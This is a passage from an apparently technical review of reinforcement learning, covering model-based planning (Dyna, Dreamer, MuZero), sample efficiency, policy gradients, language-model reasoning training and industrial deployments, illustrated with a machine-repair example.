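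The simplest Dyna model stores only the latest outcome of each action. This works in a maze where nothing is random, but badly in the workshop. The last good machine wore out after one period, so the agent would plan as if every good machine did, and its values would settle at 18.9 and 11.1. If that machine had stayed good, the agent would plan as if good machines lasted forever, and the values would be 50 and 36.

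Sutton tested an early version on a 6-by-9 maze with a reward only at the goal. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, the agent usually followed the shortest route by its fourth trip. An agent without planning learned one more step of the route on each trip, working back from the goal, while the planning agent worked out most of the route during its second trip. Rawat ran the Q-learning version for 3,000 steps on a similar maze whose opening moved partway through. Over 30 runs, the agent reached the goal an average of 3.5 times without planning, 39.2 times with five imagined steps per real step and 52.0 times with fifty.

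These gains come from extra computation, and replay can provide much of the same benefit. When van Hasselt and colleagues gave a replaying agent and a Dyna agent the same number of updates per real step on a small maze, both agents improved at a similar rate.

### Dreamer and MuZero

A table of outcomes doesn't work for video games, so later programs learn the model with neural networks. Dreamer, a series of agents that Rawat reviews, compresses each screen into a short list of numbers and learns to predict the next list and the reward. It trains these networks partly by having them reconstruct the screen. The agent then practises on imagined sequences that start from real situations and run for a fixed number of steps, and it uses a value estimate to account for later rewards. The third version used the same settings on more than 150 tasks and learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch.

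DeepMind's MuZero (2020) has a model that predicts the reward, the value of the position and the move its search would choose, but not the screen or the board. It uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. At Go, chess and shogi, it matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that searched using the real rules. MuZero planned without the rules, but during training a program that implemented them still carried out its moves.

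A model of this kind can give correct values even when it describes the world incorrectly. In the repair problem, it could predict that running a good machine always leads to an invented "half-worn" condition worth 25. The value of running is then 10 + 0.8 × 25 = 30, which is correct, although no machine is ever half-worn. But 25 is right only if the workshop repairs worn machines. If the workshop always runs them, good and worn machines are worth 23.3 and 10, so the invented condition should be worth 16.7. Rawat cites 2025 work on the same weakness, which found that training a model only to get values right does nothing to keep it accurate as the policy changes.

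### How much data a model saves

The cleanest theoretical comparison assumes a simulator that returns one new outcome for every state-action pair in each round. With n states, m actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the goal is to estimate every action value to within ε. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* compares the number of samples plain Q-learning needs with the minimum any method needs. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the ratios are meaningful. The examples have four state-action pairs and an ε of 0.1.

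| Method | Samples needed | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | nm/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 50,000 | 400 million |
| Count outcomes, then plan | the same | 50,000 | 400 million |
| Plain Q-learning | nm/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 250,000 | 40 billion |

Plain Q-learning needs more data than an optimal method by a factor of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), because the maximum in its target turns noise into overestimates. When each state has only one action, there is nothing to maximise and the extra factor disappears. With two actions, the extra factor can be unavoidable. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* gives a four-state problem in which the data plain Q-learning needs grows with the fourth power of the horizon.

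Not every model-free method has this gap. A 2019 variant of Q-learning by Martin Wainwright periodically averages many samples to get an accurate reference target, then learns only corrections to that target until it computes the next one. It reaches the best possible rate without estimating any transition probabilities.

Benchmark comparisons of model-based and model-free agents have given mixed results. In 2019 Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues published an agent that learned a model of Atari games and did well after two hours of play. They compared it with Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network that its designers had tuned for far longer training. Van Hasselt and colleagues reran Rainbow with more updates per real step and longer returns. This version matched the model-based agent after 70,000 decisions, and after 100,000 its median score was about 25% higher. It used 3.2 million replayed steps,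 while the model-based agent used 15.2 million steps generated by its model.

Learned models look better in simulated robotics. Rawat reports that a 2019 method by Michael Janner and colleagues taught a four-legged robot to run in about 300,000 steps, while a leading model-free method took about 3 million. TD-MPC2, from 2024, plans a few steps ahead with a learned model and uses an action value to estimate the return after that. With the same settings for every task, it beat both a strong model-free method and DreamerV3 on 104 control tasks. In 2026, though, Lintunen and Machado's model-free agent roughly matched a leading model-based agent on hard Atari games.

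In a 2026 simulation, Rawat gave several agents 500 steps to manage a retailer and its supplier. An agent with a learned model ended with a cost of 8.00 per period, against 6.61 for the best possible policy and 211 for a deep Q-network. Rawat notes that the comparison is lopsided because the model-based agent started with the form of the best policy and only had to find its settings. A simple rule with no learned model ended at 9.84, but lost half as much as the model-based agent over the whole run because it made no costly mistakes while learning.

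### When the model is wrong

If the workshop's learned model wrongly predicts that a worn machine recovers by itself three times in ten, the planner values running a worn machine at 21.4 and repairing it at 20.8. It therefore never orders a repair, and the workshop's real return from a worn machine is 10. Any predicted chance of recovery above one in four leads to the same mistake. Planning tends to act on errors like this because it takes the action with the highest predicted value, which is often one the model overvalues.

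An agent that keeps updating its model will correct this mistake. Every worn machine that stays worn lowers the predicted chance of recovery, until repairing looks better. But an error that makes an action look worse than it is can last forever. Suppose repairs used to cost 10, and the supplier has since cut the price to 4. At the old price, a repair is worth 8.7 and running a worn machine is worth 10, so the agent never orders a repair and never learns the new price.

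Sutton showed both effects by changing a maze during training. When a barrier closed the short route, the Dyna agents that used Q-learning found the other route after about 800 steps. When a shortcut opened instead, only an agent with an exploration bonus found it. The bonus for an action grew with the square root of the time since the agent had last tried it. With the bonus, the agent earned slightly less reward while the maze stayed the same.

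Small prediction errors can grow over a long imagined sequence. If each prediction adds an error of 0.01 and the model magnifies existing errors by 10% per step, the total error is 0.06 after five steps and 11.6 after 50. Janner and colleagues therefore started each imagined sequence from a real state and kept it short. According to Rawat, sequences of five to fifteen steps usually worked best, and those much longer than 25 steps were too inaccurate to help.

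Other model errors do not change the policy. In the repair problem, the planner chooses the right policy whatever probability the model gives for a good machine wearing out, provided the rest of the table is right. In Rawat's two-state engine problem, all 1,600 models estimated from samples gave the right policy, although with 25 samples per pair the values were off by 0.50 on average. A more accurate model is therefore not always more useful. Rawat cites a 2020 study by Nathan Lambert and colleagues in which the correlation between a model's accuracy and the return from planning with it was as low as 0.07 on one simulated robot.

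Learned models can also make values diverge. An agent might draw real states from its buffer and use the model to predict the next states. If the model predicts states that aren't in the buffer, the agent uses their values in its targets but never corrects those values, which is another case of the deadly triad. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that TD learning with a linear value function is stable if the agent replays complete episodes uniformly, but can diverge if a learned model supplies the next states.

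They suggest two safer uses of a model. An agent can use it to predict backwards, from a real state to a state and action that might have led there. A bad prediction then changes the value of an imaginary state rather than a real one. In their small maze, this was faster than predicting forwards. The agent can also use the model only to choose its next action, without changing the learned values. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent walks into a wall and collects the data needed to correct the model.

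### Adjusting the policy directly

A policy-gradient method makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. For a policy π with weights θ, the simplest update is

θ ← θ + αG ∇ log π(a | s),

where G is the return from that action onward. The last factor is the direction in which the weights have to move to make action a more likely in state s.

Suppose the workshop always runs a good machine and repairs a worn one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 it repairs half the time. Under this policy a good machine is worth 28 and a worn one 17, while repairing a worn machine is worth 18.4 and running it 15.6. The gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action is ½ for a repair and −½ for a run, so on average a repair moves θ up by 9.2α and a run moves it down by 7.8α. Each happens half the time, so the average change is 0.7α upwards. This makes repair, the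 better action, more likely, but single updates are more than ten times as large as the average change.

Subtracting a baseline from the return removes most of this noise. A baseline of 17, the value of the worn machine, leaves 1.4 for repairing and −1.4 for running. Either action now moves θ up by 0.7α on average, because making a run less likely makes a repair more likely. With a step size of 0.1, one such update raises the chance of a repair from 50% to about 51.7%.

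An actor-critic method learns the policy, called the actor, and uses a learned value function, called the critic, as the baseline. The critic's TD error can also replace the return, so the agent can update the policy without waiting for the full return. Here the TD error is −4 + 0.8 × 28 − 17 = 1.4 for a repair and 2 + 0.8 × 17 − 17 = −1.4 for a run. With this replacement, errors in the critic push the policy in a wrong direction.

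Xie and colleagues tested two well-known methods that combine these parts differently. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, samples actions from its policy, makes those that worked well more likely, and limits how far the policy can change in one update. It needs fresh data from the current policy. Deep deterministic policy gradient, or DDPG, learns action values from a buffer of old data and adjusts the policy towards actions with higher values. It suits decisions such as order quantities, where there are too many possible actions to compare them all.

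Policy gradients can use old data, but they need importance sampling, which weights each action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. YouTube trained one of its video recommenders this way, on logs from earlier recommenders. Its engineers estimated the old probabilities and capped the weights at about 20 to control the noise. According to Rawat, raising the cap to about 148 cut viewing time by 0.52%. The engineers preferred policy gradients to Q-learning, whose target would take a maximum over millions of videos, most with little data, but they didn't publish a comparison of the two methods.

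### Why language models learn to reason this way

When a language model writes an answer, each small piece of text, or token, is an action, and the state is the question plus the text so far. Rawat treats the training of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, as a bandit problem. The model writes one reply to a prompt, a second model scores it, and the episode ends. Developers use much the same method to train models to reason, except that the score often comes from checking whether the final answer is correct.

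Policy gradients suit the training of language models for several reasons. Developers can generate new answers whenever they have the computing power, so they have little need to reuse old ones. The reward comes only at the end of an answer. In an answer of 4,000 tokens, one-step Q-learning would have to pass that reward back through 4,000 estimates, each with its own error, whereas a policy gradient uses the reward directly. Training also starts from a model that already writes sensible text, which is a policy and not a set of action values.

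Old answers quickly become less useful. If an update makes each token of a 4,000-token answer 0.1% more likely, the importance weight for the whole answer is 1.001^4,000, or about 55.

The baseline can be as simple as the average reward over several answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right three times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The baseline is 0.375, so each correct answer scores 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. DeepSeek used a method of this kind, without a critic, to train its R1 reasoning model, released in January 2025.

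This method gives every token in an answer the same credit, including good steps in an answer that went wrong later. A value function could do better by estimating the chance of success before and after each step. If the chance fell from 40% to 10%, the step was probably a mistake.

Researchers tried to add this information in 2025. Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the value networks in ordinary PPO were barely better than chance at comparing alternative steps in a solution. Their method, VinePPO, returns to a point within an answer, has the model finish it several times, and uses the average result as the value. ByteDance's method, VAPO, instead improves the critic, partly by training it before the policy begins to change. A model trained with VAPO scored 60.4 on a 2024 US mathematics competition, against 50.4 for the company's earlier method without a critic. These results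 suggest that value functions can help once they are accurate enough, though both methods still use them to support a policy gradient.

The case for learning action values should get stronger as attempts take more time and compute. An agent that works for hours on a task before it gets a reward can't quickly produce eight attempts for every update, so discarding old attempts is wasteful.

### Robots and expensive samples

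In robotics, the choice of method depends heavily on how hard it is to collect data. Engineers usually teach robots to walk in simulators that run thousands of copies at once, and they mostly use PPO because the simulators produce new samples quickly. Handling objects is harder to simulate, and a real robot that makes ten decisions a second would need 58 days without a break to make the deep Q-network's 50 million decisions. Learning from old data is then worth the trouble, and methods that learn action values can do it without importance weights.

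In a 2025 paper, Jianlan Luo and colleagues taught real robot arms precise assembly tasks in one to two and a half hours. Their method learned action values from a buffer of demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections by a person who took over when the robot went wrong. Later that year, the company Physical Intelligence trained a value function on a similar mixture of data, used it to label which actions had gone better than expected, and trained a large robot policy on the labelled data. Like ROVE, both systems depend on human help, so they don't show that a robot could learn such tasks from its own trials alone.

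### Results against a baseline

Companies have compared a few learned systems with what they used before. The Tmall figures come from Xie and colleagues, and the others come from Rawat.

| System | What the learned part sets | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tmall stock | order quantities | simulation of the old method | goods sell one or two days sooner, with no more stockouts |
| DiDi ride-hailing | the value of having a driver in a place | the old system, alternating every three hours | driver income up 1.3% |
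| China Lodging hotels | average discount | similar hotels | revenue per available room up 11.8% |
| Alibaba search adverts | hourly bidding level | bidding by keyword | purchases per unit of cost up 13.0% |
| Meta adverts | settings of an existing bidding rule | the same rule, old settings | company's performance measure up 0.16–0.17% |
| YouTube video compression | compression level of each frame | the standard controller | about 4% fewer bits on live traffic |
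| Cooling of two buildings | temperature targets and equipment switching | a controller based on fixed rules | 9% and 13% less energy |

In every row, the learner controls one part of a larger system. At DiDi, an ordinary matching program assigns drivers to passengers every two seconds, and the learned values only change how it ranks possible matches. A table of state values is enough because the program already has each trip's destination. The video system, which uses MuZero, is the only one listed that plans with a learned model, although it skips the search after training to save time.

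In a trial before its main rollout, Tmall's system cut the time that goods spent in stock by 9.5 days. But Alibaba had picked products with obvious inventory problems, which would probably have improved somewhat anyway. The hotel result comes from only five hotels. Alibaba's advertising results show that a simulator can mislead by leaving out competition. An agent that ignored its competitors raised purchases per unit of cost by 35% on ten adverts that didn't compete with one another, but by only 6% on a thousand that did. The 13% in the table came from giving every advertiser's agent a shared reward as well as its own.

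The Tmall case also tests whether learning action values is worthwhile when a company already has a usable model. An alternative is to use calculus to trace each order's effect through the stock formula and adjust the policy to reduce the total loss directly. Unmodified DDPG did much worse than this method on Alibaba's data, and its share of days out of stock was 8 percentage points higher. Xie and colleagues then changed the networks' outputs in two ways. The policy set a target level of total stock and ordered the difference, and it tied that target to recent and forecast demand. With both changes, DDPG beat the best version of the alternative by the equivalent of about 0.8 points of stockouts, under the company's rule that one point is worth two days of stock.

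In small artificial tests, the direct method overfitted with only five training histories and did best with ten. This suggests that learning action values needs less data because it shares what the agent learns across days. But the inventory theory behind the stock targets mattered at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

Using old records to choose which policy to deploy is also difficult. Rawat simulated a shop that had to rank six discount policies from logs of 500 episodes. When the log came from random discounts, a standard method of estimating policy values ranked them no better than chance. The best policy was never to discount. That policy slowly changed what customers expected to pay, and 75% of the situations it led to were rare or missing in the random log. A log from seven different past policies covered those situations, and the correlation between estimated and true rankings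 rose to 0.70.

### When exact planning is possible

In Rawat's 2026 simulations, exact planning generally matched or beat sampled learning, though the gap was sometimes small. On one economic growth model, PPO matched exact planning to within its margin of error, and DDPG did about 2% worse. On small fleets of buses, a deep Q-network came within 1% of exact planning.

A planner given the true model has a built-in advantage, so a fairer test makes it estimate the model. In Rawat's fishery problem, the agent decides how much to catch each period while the fish stock grows back. Over 500 periods, an agent that estimated the growth rate and planned by dynamic programming earned 14.7 units less reward than the best policy, while tabular Q-learning earned 274.7 less. However, the planner had the right form of growth equation, and Rawat chose the problem to favour methods that use such knowledge.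 Many businesses have similar knowledge; for example, warehouse managers know how deliveries add to stock, even if they can't predict demand.

Some problems don't need a sequential method. Facebook's platform for deploying reinforcement learning, which Rawat also describes, first fits a model to the logs and makes two checks. If nothing in the state helps predict the next state, the problem is not sequential. If no part of the state both responds to the action and predicts reward, a bandit method is enough.

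### Learning without a final version

Most of these systems learn for a while and then act with fixed weights. Alibaba aims to retrain its stock policy about every six weeks. DiDi comes closer to continual learning because it updates its table of values every ten seconds.

Richard Sutton believes that an agent should never stop learning. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's startup, to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The lab wants to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton argues that intelligence comes from an agent's experience while it is running, and that a dataset prepared by people can't replace that experience. He calls current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wants to rework them thoroughly.

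For example, a policy with fixed weights would never adjust to the workshop's cheaper repairs, however well its designers had trained it on the old price.

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied to an earlier version of Sutton's argument. He pointed out that animals don't learn everything from experience, since a newborn zebra can run within minutes. Evolution gives animals much of their ability at birth, and training on human text is a crude substitute that gives a language model somewhere to start. An agent that began with random weights would face the combination lock's problem in almost every task.

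This is a good reply to the claim that prepared data is the wrong place to begin, but it doesn't show that learning should stop when an agent is deployed. An agent could start from human text and then keep learning for years. The main obstacle is loss of plasticity, which also affects deep Q-networks.
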